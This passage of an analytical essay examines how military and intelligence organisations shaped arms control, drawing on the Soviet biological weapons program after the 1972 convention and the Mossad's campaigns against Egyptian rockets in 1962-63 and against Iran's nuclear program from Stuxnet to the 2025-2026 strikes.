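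The laboratories also have a strategic reason for caution. Experts interviewed for a Defense News article (Losey 2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China would probably learn more from each new one.

American officials have also accused China of testing in secret. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground space to muffle the shock (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). China is alleged to have used this method. Better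 detection was one of the Chiefs' four conditions in 1963, and it would make a complete ban easier to verify. It could also produce the evidence of Chinese testing that supporters of new American tests would need.

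## The Soviet biological weapons program after the 1972 ban

The American armed services and weapons laboratories argued about arms agreements openly and obeyed the limits that resulted. Soviet organizations responded differently to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed on April 10, 1972. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons program in history and kept it going until the Soviet state collapsed.

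President Nixon had already renounced the American program in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that Moscow first opposed the idea, then changed its position in 1971. The treaty provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

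### Biopreparat

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top-secret edict in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organization called Biopreparat. A joint decree of the Communist Party and the government followed in 1973, and Biopreparat began work in 1974. It was officially a civilian enterprise and did make drugs and vaccines, but it secretly reported to a directorate of the General Staff, the military's central command.

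| Organization | Its part in the program | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and Central Committee | Approved the program by secret decree | A weapon that rivals did not know about |
| Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) | Oversaw the program as a whole | Authority over a new branch of the arms industry |
| 15th Directorate of the General Staff | Directed the program and ran its military side | Its reason to exist |
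| Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry | Served as Biopreparat's official parent | Investment and cover for its factories |
| Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries | Supplied institutes and expertise | Money and modern laboratories |

In 1972 the government set up an interagency council on molecular biology, which brought most of these organizations together. FAS lists the defense ministry, the military-industrial complex and the Academy of Sciences among the council's members.

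Estimates of the program's size depend on what they include. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Biopreparat alone had about 40 sites, including a dozen major complexes, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*. Most estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, later told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the whole program. But roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, and many employees knew little about the purpose of the other work.

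### The general and the biochemist

The defense ministry had run a smaller biological weapons program since the 1920s. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, recalled that by the late 1960s it had become so unproductive that the high command considered closing it. Some officers thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision probably helped their case, since the Americans had concluded that biological weapons had little military use.

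Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had directed the program since the 1950s and stood to lose it. He found an ally in Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers while in his thirties. Ovchinnikov's problem was that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Until 1964, Soviet leaders had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

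Vladimir Pasechnik, who later ran a Biopreparat institute, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biology for weapons. According to colleagues, Ovchinnikov said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and funds for his field. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

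This looks like a small version of Snyder's logrolling. Smirnov's program needed a scientific breakthrough to survive, and Ovchinnikov needed the military's money to rescue his science. Both could justify the bargain by warning that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons.

The VPK's stake developed later. Zilinskas thinks the government largely left it out of the original decision because none of the arms industries it supervised knew anything about biotechnology. But once the program existed, the VPK became crucial to keeping it going. CISSM (2019), a research center at the University of Maryland, describes the VPK as responsible for overseeing every aspect of the program.

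The evidence for this history is uneven. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the fullest study, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, drew on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other sources. These scientists knew Ovchinnikov's reputation well, but none had a clearance high enough to follow top-level decisions. The military's files are still closed, so accounts of what Smirnov told the General Staff are mostly inference.

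### What the diplomats knew

Five agencies drew up Soviet positions on arms control: the Central Committee, the VPK, the defense ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, who both had experience of the system, describes the process. The agencies tried to agree on a paper before it went to the Politburo, which gave the military a good chance of stopping anything it disliked. One such paper, on nuclear and space weapons, appears in the Online Archive of California's *Biographical File 1966-1999*. Lev Zaikov for the party, Vladimir Kryuchkov for the KGB, Eduard Shevardnadze for the foreign ministry, Dmitri Yazov for the defense ministry and Igor Belousov for the VPK sent it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

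The foreign ministry was only one of the five bodies and relied on the others for facts about Soviet weapons. During the first SALT talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation. The biological program was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. Very few civilian officials had the special clearance it required.

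Some of the diplomats who defended the Soviet Union knew that its military had no intention of giving up its biological weapons. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet disarmament ambassador, recalled that the defense ministry had accepted the convention because nobody would check whether the Soviet Union obeyed it.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and diplomats repeated the story for more than a decade. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. The images were suggestive but could not prove what the plant made.

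Scientists also helped maintain the front. On October 6, 1989, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss biological weapons control, according to minutes titled *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences*. They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had directed. Its current director has said that secret decrees made the institute one of those chiefly responsible for what he calls the country's "biosecurity" work.

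### The 1990 papers

A few weeks after that meeting, Pasechnik defected to Britain and began to describe Biopreparat. Soviet officials knew he could expose the program. Their response is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept papers that Hoffman (2010) published in translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

On January 5, 1990, the foreign ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution on Sverdlovsk. It proposed telling the West that Moscow was investigating the accident and offering to exchange some information with the United States. Defense Minister Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov backed down the next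 day, calling his ministry's text "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov should never have circulated it.

The American and British ambassadors protested formally on May 14. On May 15 Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the program at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account and concludes that officials were lying to each other, to their president and to the world. The letter is the clearest sign that Gorbachev knew some details, but what he knew before then is uncertain.

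That summer officials met twice in Zaikov's office to prepare Shevardnadze for talks with US Secretary of State James Baker. Shevardnadze's notes for August 1 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." He alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying was always unproductive.

The foreign ministry first suggested a little openness and the defense ministry stopped it, which fits both ministries' interests. By August, however, the foreign minister was helping with the cover-up, and Gorbachev had at least a partial account from Zaikov, so the papers do not show that the generals simply deceived the politicians. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) concludes that Gorbachev tried to end the program, although the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

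The American and British governments handled Pasechnik's reports quietly. President George H. W. Bush did not raise them with Gorbachev at their Malta summit in December 1989, when they had German unification and Gorbachev's weakening position to discuss. This quiet approach probably made the program's defenders safer, since a public accusation would have forced Gorbachev to respond. American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

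### Yeltsin's decree and the Trilateral process

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and that April he ordered an end to the offensive program. He made a committee responsible for compliance and put it under Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had made his career in chemical weapons. Yeltsin therefore had to rely on men from the weapons establishment to tell him whether it was following his order.

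In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement that began the Trilateral process. They agreed to visits to any nonmilitary biological site in Russia, with samples and interviews, followed by visits to similar American and British sites. They agreed only to work out terms for visiting military sites, and they never did. Experts toured civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, and then the talks gradually ended. Zilinskas says the Russian defense ministry undermined Yeltsin by keeping its biological institutes running and their work secret.

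Biopreparat and the defense ministry's institutes fared very differently after 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the former Soviet states cut or ended funding for about fifty research and production centers, leaving thousands of weapons scientists without enough work. Some of these centers could sell drugs and vaccines or accept foreign grants for former weapons scientists, so they had a reason to let outsiders in. The defense ministry's institutes still had a protector and a military budget, so they had much less to gain from visitors.

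### Why the program survived the treaty

Histories of the program offer three main explanations: institutional interest, a sincere belief that the United States was cheating, and the convention's lack of inspections. Zilinskas gives most weight to the alliance between Smirnov and Ovchinnikov. Anthony Rimmington, in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), pays more attention to the civilian microbiology industry, whose factories gave Biopreparat cover and capacity it could use in a war. In both accounts, the program had beneficiaries well outside the army.

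Soviet leaders also had military reasons for approving the program. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in nuclear forces and worried about China's huge population after border fighting in 1969. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that good relations with the West would be temporary and that massive military programs would continue. If so, the organizations running the biological program in the 1970s were carrying out the leaders' policy and had no need to defy them. The organizations' interests shaped the advice leaders received, but the leaders chose to sign the treaty and break it.

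The belief that the Americans were cheating became less reasonable over time. The United States had a large program in 1967, when a Soviet decree reviewed it. Between 1970 and 1972, however, American officials destroyed their biological weapons in front of journalists. The Soviet health minister toured a former weapons site in August 1972 and complained that his visit had been superficial. Soviet officials then maintained that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, which no tour of a military base could disprove. They required much stronger evidence to be reassured than to be alarmed, which is one of Kaufmann's signs.

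Raymond Garthoff has argued that American counterintelligence used double agents to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was continuing a secret biological weapons program. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think a false belief in American work may have contributed to the "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. If the American deception worked, some Soviet intelligence officers had better grounds for their warnings than the public evidence suggests.

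KGB officers told most of the scientists that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, and the scientists had little chance to learn otherwise. Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no program. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that would accuse the United States, and he resigned soon afterward. Alibek later worked in the American biodefense industry, which gave him a reason to emphasize the danger from Russia, but other scientists gave similar accounts of the briefings. Zilinskas thinks that senior KGB and military intelligence officers had seen enough raw reporting to know that the United States had no such program.

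The lack of inspections made cheating much easier, and Israelyan's recollection suggests that this mattered to the military when it agreed to the treaty. But the United States was bound by the same weak treaty and had given up its weapons before the treaty existed. Inspections would probably have made Biopreparat considerably harder to run without removing anyone's reasons for wanting it. Even in the 1990s, after Russia's president had publicly ordered the work to stop, foreign experts could not get into the military sites.

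The collapse of the Soviet Union and its budget broke up most of the program. Pasechnik's defection had made denial harder, and Yeltsin's decree removed the program's legal backing, but neither gave the civilian leadership a reliable way to find out what the defense ministry's institutes were doing.

### Allegations about Russian sites today

After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and returned to the position that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded in its April compliance report that Russia has an offensive program and is violating the convention. The department said Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" what it inherited. The public evidence it cited was the secrecy of the military sites, incomplete Russian declarations and expensive renovations at a defense ministry institute that once worked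 on biological weapons, in Sergiyev Posad near Moscow.

The renovation and secrecy are suspicious, but they would also fit a defensive program that Russian officers wanted to hide. The State Department may have better evidence that it cannot publish, but its record on this subject is mixed. The first such report, in 1984, accused the Soviets of keeping an offensive biological program and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins, as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Pasechnik confirmed the first charge. The second rested heavily on "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which Matthew Meselson and other scientists later attributed to bee droppings.

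Russian officials have added to the suspicion. In 2012 Defense Minister Anatoly Serdyukov told Putin that his ministry was planning weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. The government later cut the remark from the public transcript, according to Zilinskas and Mauger (2018).

In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service accused Russia of running a secret biological complex on an island in Tver Oblast, northwest of Moscow, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Intelligence*. A week later a representative of the service said more cautiously, in an interview covered by NV's *HUR*, that the laboratory "may" be conducting research related to biological weapons. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in making such a charge, but journalists found some support for it. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked the island to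 an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, from RFE/RL's Russian-language counterpart Radio Svoboda, found that a military man heads the center, which was under construction from 2021 to 2025. These links make military work there more likely, but they do not establish that the work is offensive.

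Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lieutenant General Aleksei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defense troops, said documents published by the United States proved that Ukraine had violated the convention. His troops also benefit if Russians believe a neighbor is preparing biological weapons. The convention still has no inspectors to visit the sites in either country.

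## Israeli intelligence against Egyptian rockets and Iranian centrifuges

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, has twice worked covertly to stop another country's technology program. In 1962 and 1963 it attacked German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt, while Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion was trying to improve relations with West Germany. Half a century later it worked against Iran's uranium enrichment while the United States and five other powers negotiated limits on it.

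The head of the Mossad fought his prime minister's policy of accommodation in 1963 and lost his job. In 2015 a later head seems to have been less hostile to negotiations than his prime minister was.

### A parade in Cairo

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired four rockets and paraded twenty more through Cairo. The news surprised the Mossad. Israeli officials had dismissed earlier reports of the program as bravado. Isser Harel, who ran both the Mossad and the domestic security service, now made the program his top priority. The account in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) draws on a 184-page study that the Mossad commissioned from its own historians in the early 1980s and recently released.

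On August 16 Harel brought Ben-Gurion a document that his agents had copied from Egyptian mailbags in Zurich. It listed the materials Egypt needed to build 900 missiles. A Mossad report described the reaction as "an atmosphere of near panic", a phrase the Jerusalem Post used as the title of its extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations. Israeli experts feared that Egypt would arm the missiles with chemical or radioactive warheads.

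The stolen papers also showed, reassuringly, that the guidance systems barely worked and that Egypt could not start mass production until the Germans fixed them. Harel concluded that the project would collapse if he removed the Germans. His agents kidnapped one of them, and according to Bergman, Harel later had him shot. The agents also sent letter bombs, some of which hurt secretaries and assistants instead of engineers.

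### Three organizations and their interests

According to Oren, three Israeli organizations followed the rockets. The Mossad was the most alarmed, but it had no staff for assessing intelligence, so its opinion was essentially Harel's. The Defense Ministry, where Shimon Peres oversaw weapons research, was much calmer. Military intelligence was responsible for the national assessment. Its chief, Meir Amit, agreed with Peres that the scientists were third-rate and that Egypt lacked the materials for a successful attack, according to The Independent's *Isser Harel*. But Amit's technical branch was closer to Harel's view.

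Harel had several reasons to think the worst. The parade had embarrassed his service. He had become famous inside the government for capturing the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1960, and he was fiercely hostile to Germany. He also saw Peres as a rival for Ben-Gurion's confidence.

Peres had just as much reason to play down the danger. German contacts were secretly helping him pay for the nuclear reactor at Dimona, and a public quarrel with West Germany could have ended that funding. Amit got Harel's job. The people with the more accurate estimate also stood to gain from it, as the American Army and Navy did when they gave the lowest figures during the missile gap.

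### Harel's resignation

Early in 1963 Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents for threatening the daughter of one of the scientists. The arrests made the affair public, and Harel leaked stories to the press about the Germans' work in Egypt. The Mossad's historians admit that it used Israeli and European journalists and paid some of them. Harel said he had not bothered Ben-Gurion, his only superior, with operational details. He shared those details privately with Foreign Minister Golda Meir, his political ally.

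On March 20 Meir told parliament that West Germany had to stop its citizens' work at once. She accused members of the German people of again taking part in acts meant to destroy Israel, according to JTA's *Israel Demands Bonn Recall Nuclear Scientists from Egypt*.

This was awkward for Ben-Gurion, who needed German reparations and wanted closer ties. He stood by Meir's statement in public. But he told Harel that he did not accept Harel's "political evaluations" of the affair, and Harel resigned, according to JTA's *Chief of Israel's Security Services Resigns; Germany Is the Issue*. The Independent reports that Ben-Gurion ordered him to resign. Ben-Gurion did not need the cabinet's approval, and the opposition lost a vote to debate the resignation by 67 to 47, according to JTA's *Knesset Defeats Motion to Debate Resignation of Security Chief*.

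Ben-Gurion still wanted the scientists out of Egypt, and JTA's *Israel Will Continue to Seek Recall of German Scientists from Egypt* reported that he meant to keep up the pressure on West Germany. He and Harel disagreed about how dangerous the rockets were and whether stopping them was worth a break with West Germany, which was helping to pay for Israel's defense.

### How dangerous the rockets looked at the time

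American officials saw some of Israel's evidence that spring. On March 22 the White House aide Robert Komer told President Kennedy that the Egyptian effort looked "far less menacing than the Israelis suggest". Komer thought the Israelis were genuinely worried, but he also suspected that they were trying to justify their agents' operations in Europe and perhaps their own nuclear program (Komer 1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*).

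US intelligence agencies reached similar conclusions in May in a secret estimate, *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963), since published by the National Security Archive. (The UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name.) They expected Egypt to deploy a few missiles by mid-1964, each carrying about 500 pounds over some 200 nautical miles. They had no evidence that Egypt was making chemical or biological weapons, and judged it unable to make radiological ones. They wrote that Egypt could not build a nuclear weapon in the foreseeable future, but that Israel might test one by 1966.

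In December the agencies called the missiles' military value "trifling", in another estimate from the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963). They put the missiles' circular error probable, the radius within which half of all shots should land, at five to ten miles. If the errors follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that one missile lands within a distance r of its target is

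P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

A missile fired at an airfield would have had about a 0.7 percent chance of landing within half a mile of its target if its error was five miles, and under 0.2 percent if its error was ten miles. If Egypt had built all 900 missiles and fired them at one airfield, and every one had worked, about six would have landed that close with the smaller error and one or two with the larger. The missiles could still have killed many people in a city the size of Tel Aviv, and a chemical warhead would not have needed much accuracy.

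The danger depended heavily on the warheads, and the evidence for special warheads was very weak. Harel did not have the American estimates in August 1962, and a captured order for 900 missiles was a good reason to investigate urgently. But by March 1963 he had known for months that the guidance systems were failing. His plan relied on that weakness, yet his public campaign gave the impression that a terrible danger was approaching. By Kaufmann's test, he accepted weak evidence for alarm and discounted better evidence for reassurance.

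The Americans also had a stake, since they wanted to keep Israel from building missiles and nuclear weapons. But their estimate was secret, and they were as skeptical of Egypt's charges about Israeli germ and chemical weapons as of Israel's charges about Egypt.

### The alarm without Harel

The exaggeration continued after Harel's departure. In November 1963 Komer and other American officials spent two days comparing estimates with General Yitzhak Rabin and Israeli military intelligence. By then the Israelis were warning that Egypt could have 1,000 missiles by 1968. According to Komer's record, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), he told Rabin that the figure reminded him of the American missile gap. He said Egypt could perhaps build that many, but he saw no convincing evidence that it was.

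Komer also complained that Israeli intelligence was "overselling" Egypt's unconventional weapons to its own government. Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor as prime minister, had described a serious missile threat to Israeli airfields in a letter, but Rabin and his colleague dismissed it when the Americans asked.

This time the army raised the alarm, and it was considering 500 new tanks, 100 missiles and a larger navy. Rabin conceded that tanks might be a better buy than missiles in purely military terms. But he argued that President Gamal Abdel Nasser might become overconfident and attack, and that Israel's leaders had to show their people a response. His argument about deterrence was reasonable, but it also supported buying what the army wanted.

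### What stopped the rocket program

Egypt never got a useful missile force from the German engineers. Ben-Gurion halted the operation, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, and Israel turned to West Germany, which offered the engineers jobs at home. Bergman writes that nearly all of them accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives". The offers may have worked partly because Harel had frightened the engineers.

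The Mossad's historians doubted that the campaign had been worthwhile and thought the affair might have been exaggerated. The campaign was expensive, and Harel had put it ahead of his agents' work against Arab armies. At one point his burglars brought in 30,000 pages within a few weeks, which kept analysts from other tasks. *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure* (Riemer and Podeh, 2026) uses the affair to show that governments which publicize secret intelligence can miss their aims, cause unwanted effects or damage themselves diplomatically.

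### Stuxnet and its disputed effect

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel and bombs. Around 2009 a computer program later named Stuxnet got into the equipment that controlled them. It sped the centrifuges up and slowed them down until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. In 2012 the New York Times reporter David Sanger described it as a joint American and Israeli operation that George W. Bush had begun and Barack Obama had expanded. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

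The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges Iran had installed. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disagreed in 2013, arguing that the evidence of damage was circumstantial, that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attacks, and that discovering Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses.

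The two sides partly measure different things. Iran could lose 1,000 machines and still enrich more uranium than the year before, because it had spare centrifuges and was learning to run the others better. To estimate the delay, an analyst has to guess how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack, and nobody outside the program can check that guess. The attack did damage the program, but probably less than the two-year estimate implies.

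The agencies involved also had an interest in how serious the threat appeared. A service that wants a sabotage mission has reason to describe the threat as urgent, and once it has the mission, it has reason to say that its work is reducing the threat. When Meir Dagan retired as head of the Mossad in January 2011, he said that Iran could not build a nuclear weapon before 2015. The forecast was good publicity for the Mossad, and it also supported Dagan's later campaign against bombing Iran.

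### Pardo and the senators

Dagan's successor, Tamir Pardo, said in December 2011 that Iran was not an existential threat to Israel, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu's Iran Exaggerations Now Clear for All To See*. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the opposite, and in September 2012 he held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations to show how close Iran was to having one.

A few weeks later the Mossad wrote in a secret assessment, since leaked, that Iran was "not performing the activity necessary to produce weapons", according to The New Arab's *Netanyahu goes nuclear... prepare for fallout*. The Mossad also warned that Iran was expanding enrichment in ways that would let it build a weapon faster once it decided to. Netanyahu's speech was mainly about enrichment too, so he and the Mossad differed more over urgency than over facts.

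In January 2015 world powers were trying to reach a nuclear agreement with Iran by June, and US senators were considering a bill to impose more sanctions if the talks failed. Netanyahu supported the bill, but Obama said he would veto it. On January 19 Pardo met a group of visiting senators.

Bloomberg soon reported that the Mossad had warned the Americans that the bill could wreck the talks. Secretary of State John Kerry quoted an Israeli intelligence official as saying that new sanctions would be like "throwing a grenade into the process". The Mossad issued a rare public denial, which Berman describes in *Contradicting Kerry, Mossad denies it opposes new Iran sanctions*. The agency admitted that Pardo had mentioned a grenade, but said he meant that sanctions would cause a temporary crisis, after which talks would resume on better terms for the West. It added that he opposed the agreement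 under negotiation and thought it would start a regional arms race.

Both accounts came from people with something to gain. Kerry wanted an Israeli ally against the bill, and the Mossad worked for a prime minister who supported it. Senator John Barrasso, who was on the trip, said only that Israeli officials did not have a uniform view.

Time reported that Netanyahu's office had removed the meeting from the senators' schedule. The office restored it after Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, threatened to cut his trip short and Israel's ambassador intervened. Netanyahu would have had little reason to cancel a briefing he expected to help him. Pardo probably disliked the agreement but was more worried than Netanyahu about destroying the talks. Even in Kerry's account, Pardo did not endorse a deal.

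### The army's opportunity

Iran and the six powers signed the agreement in July 2015. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and stored the rest under the inspectors' seals. This took about thirteen times as many machines out of use as Stuxnet may have destroyed, though Iran could reinstall them if the agreement failed.

In January 2016, General Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, called the nuclear agreement with Iran a "strategic turning point" with many risks but also opportunities (Eisenkot 2016, *The Challenges Facing the Israel Defense Forces, 2015–2016*). He said that it rolled back Iran's nuclear potential and that Iran would probably keep to it for about five years, though he did not believe Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions. He also warned that planning for the worst case was as dangerous as being too optimistic. According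 to Ynet's *Eizenkot*, he noted that Israel's top leaders, and the Prime Minister's Office in particular, talked only about the risks.

Eisenkot's army did not depend on the Iranian nuclear threat. He considered the main threat to his forces to be Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon, which had close to 100,000 rockets and missiles. Israelis were also demanding that the government spend less on defense and more on social needs. A few quieter years on the nuclear question would let him use a tight budget elsewhere. His assessment therefore suited the army, but he also passed up a chance to ask for more money by repeating the prime minister's warnings.

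### The CIA's position

The CIA had helped sabotage Iran's program, according to Sanger and others, and its director, John Brennan, publicly supported the agreement. In April 2015 he said he was surprised by how much Iran had conceded. He called it "wholly disingenuous" for people who knew the facts to say the deal gave Iran a path to a bomb, as quoted in RFE/RL's *CIA Chief Praises Iran Nuclear Deal*.

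Brennan was defending his president's policy, so his support is weak evidence about what the agency would have done on its own. The agreement also took little away from the CIA. A few weeks earlier, Brennan had hinted that the United States still had secret ways to stop Iran from building a bomb, according to the Wisconsin Project's *CIA Hints at Secret Means to Stop an Iranian Bomb*. Inspectors would now collect information inside Iranian plants, but the CIA would still have to look for secret plants.

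Better evidence of the CIA's independence came after President Donald Trump left the agreement. In January 2019 Gina Haspel, whom Trump had appointed as director, told senators that Iran was technically still complying. Trump responded that his intelligence officials should perhaps go back to school. Haspel had contradicted his argument for his Iran policy, even though that policy gave her agency more work.

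### Yossi Cohen and the American withdrawal

Netanyahu chose his national security adviser, Yossi Cohen, to replace Pardo in January 2016. Cohen soon brought the Mossad's public position into line with the prime minister's. He said that the agreement had made the region more dangerous, according to World Israel News.

In January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Netanyahu presented it on television on April 30. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman 2019) treats such presentations as a deliberate Israeli policy of using secrets to put pressure on other states. Harel's leaks in 1963 were similar, but he used them against his own prime minister's policy, while Mossad under Cohen supplied material for a campaign that the prime minister led.

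Most of the documents were about work that Iran had stopped or broken up around 2003. They showed that Iran had lied about this work and kept the knowledge it would need to resume it, but not that it was exceeding the limits on enrichment. International inspectors continued to report that it was within those limits. Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, eight days after the presentation. He had promised during his 2016 campaign to abandon the agreement, so the archive probably gave him a better argument for a decision he already wanted to make.

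Iran began to break the limits in 2019. In April 2021, a few days after talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Israeli media attributed it to the Mossad. Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before. The sabotage may have damaged many centrifuges, but Iran's response made a new agreement harder to reach.

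The army's view had also changed. In January 2021 Eisenkot's successor, Aviv Kohavi, said that even an improved agreement would be bad and "must not be enabled", Israel National News reported. That summer he pressed American officials on the agreement's shortcomings and on other ways to stop Iran, according to Crisis Group. By the end of the year Israeli media had reported funding of about five billion shekels to prepare for a possible attack. In 2022 David Barnea, who had followed Cohen at the Mossad, called the agreement then under discussion a strategic disaster.

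### War in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators the American agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium was far larger than any other country without nuclear weapons had held. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Israeli officials said they had new intelligence about weapons work. Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on June 22.

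The argument over the results resembled the one over Stuxnet. In a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran by only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild key sites. Neither estimate deserved much confidence that week, because analysts usually need more than a few days to assess underground bomb damage.

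Mossad agents had prepared drones and other weapons inside Iran for the June attack. After the ceasefire, Barnea told his staff that the agency would remain active there.

According to Ifri, a French research institute, the United States and Israel began a second, much larger campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Yossi Melman, a journalist who has covered Israeli intelligence for decades, said in Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* that the war plan included an attempt to put former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in power. Melman called the plan "ludicrous" and said the Mossad had worked on the idea for years. It failed when a strike meant for Ahmadinejad's guards wounded him.

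If Melman is right, the Mossad had moved from delaying a technology program to replacing a government. American analysts were more doubtful about what force could achieve. *Classified US intelligence report suggests Iran regime unlikely to fall or change* relays a Washington Post story, based on three anonymous sources, that the National Intelligence Council had considered both a limited attack on Iran's leaders and a large one. This evidence is thin and secondhand, but it fits the earlier pattern, in which American agencies gave cautious assessments that did little to restrain their president.

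INSS's *More Than a Mediator* describes Egypt, the target of Harel's campaign, as one of the mediators trying to end the war. Melman's account covers the Mossad's plans for the war but not its advice about a settlement. The public record of the agency's conduct in 2025 and 2026 shows a service eager to expand its mission, but not one blocking a deal its government wanted.

### Why the Mossad resisted in 1963 and hesitated in 2015

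Ben-Gurion's policy of seeking better relations with West Germany required ending Harel's campaign, because Harel's agents were attacking German citizens, some of them in Germany. Harel stood to lose his largest mission and his influence over Israel's German policy, and in the end he also lost his career.

The 2015 agreement threatened the Mossad much less. Israel was not a party to it, and nobody had asked it to stop spying on Iran or sabotaging Iranian plants. One annex offered Iran training in protecting its nuclear sites from sabotage, which would have made the Mossad's work somewhat harder, but the agency would still have been needed to watch for cheating. Eisenkot wanted Israel to give high priority to monitoring Iran over the next fifteen years.

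The alternative to diplomacy had also changed. For Harel it was sabotage, which he preferred. Dagan, Pardo and their colleagues had spent years worrying that Netanyahu would order an air attack, which could have started a war without destroying the program. A service in that position could dislike an agreement and still prefer it to a war that would put its methods and agents at risk.

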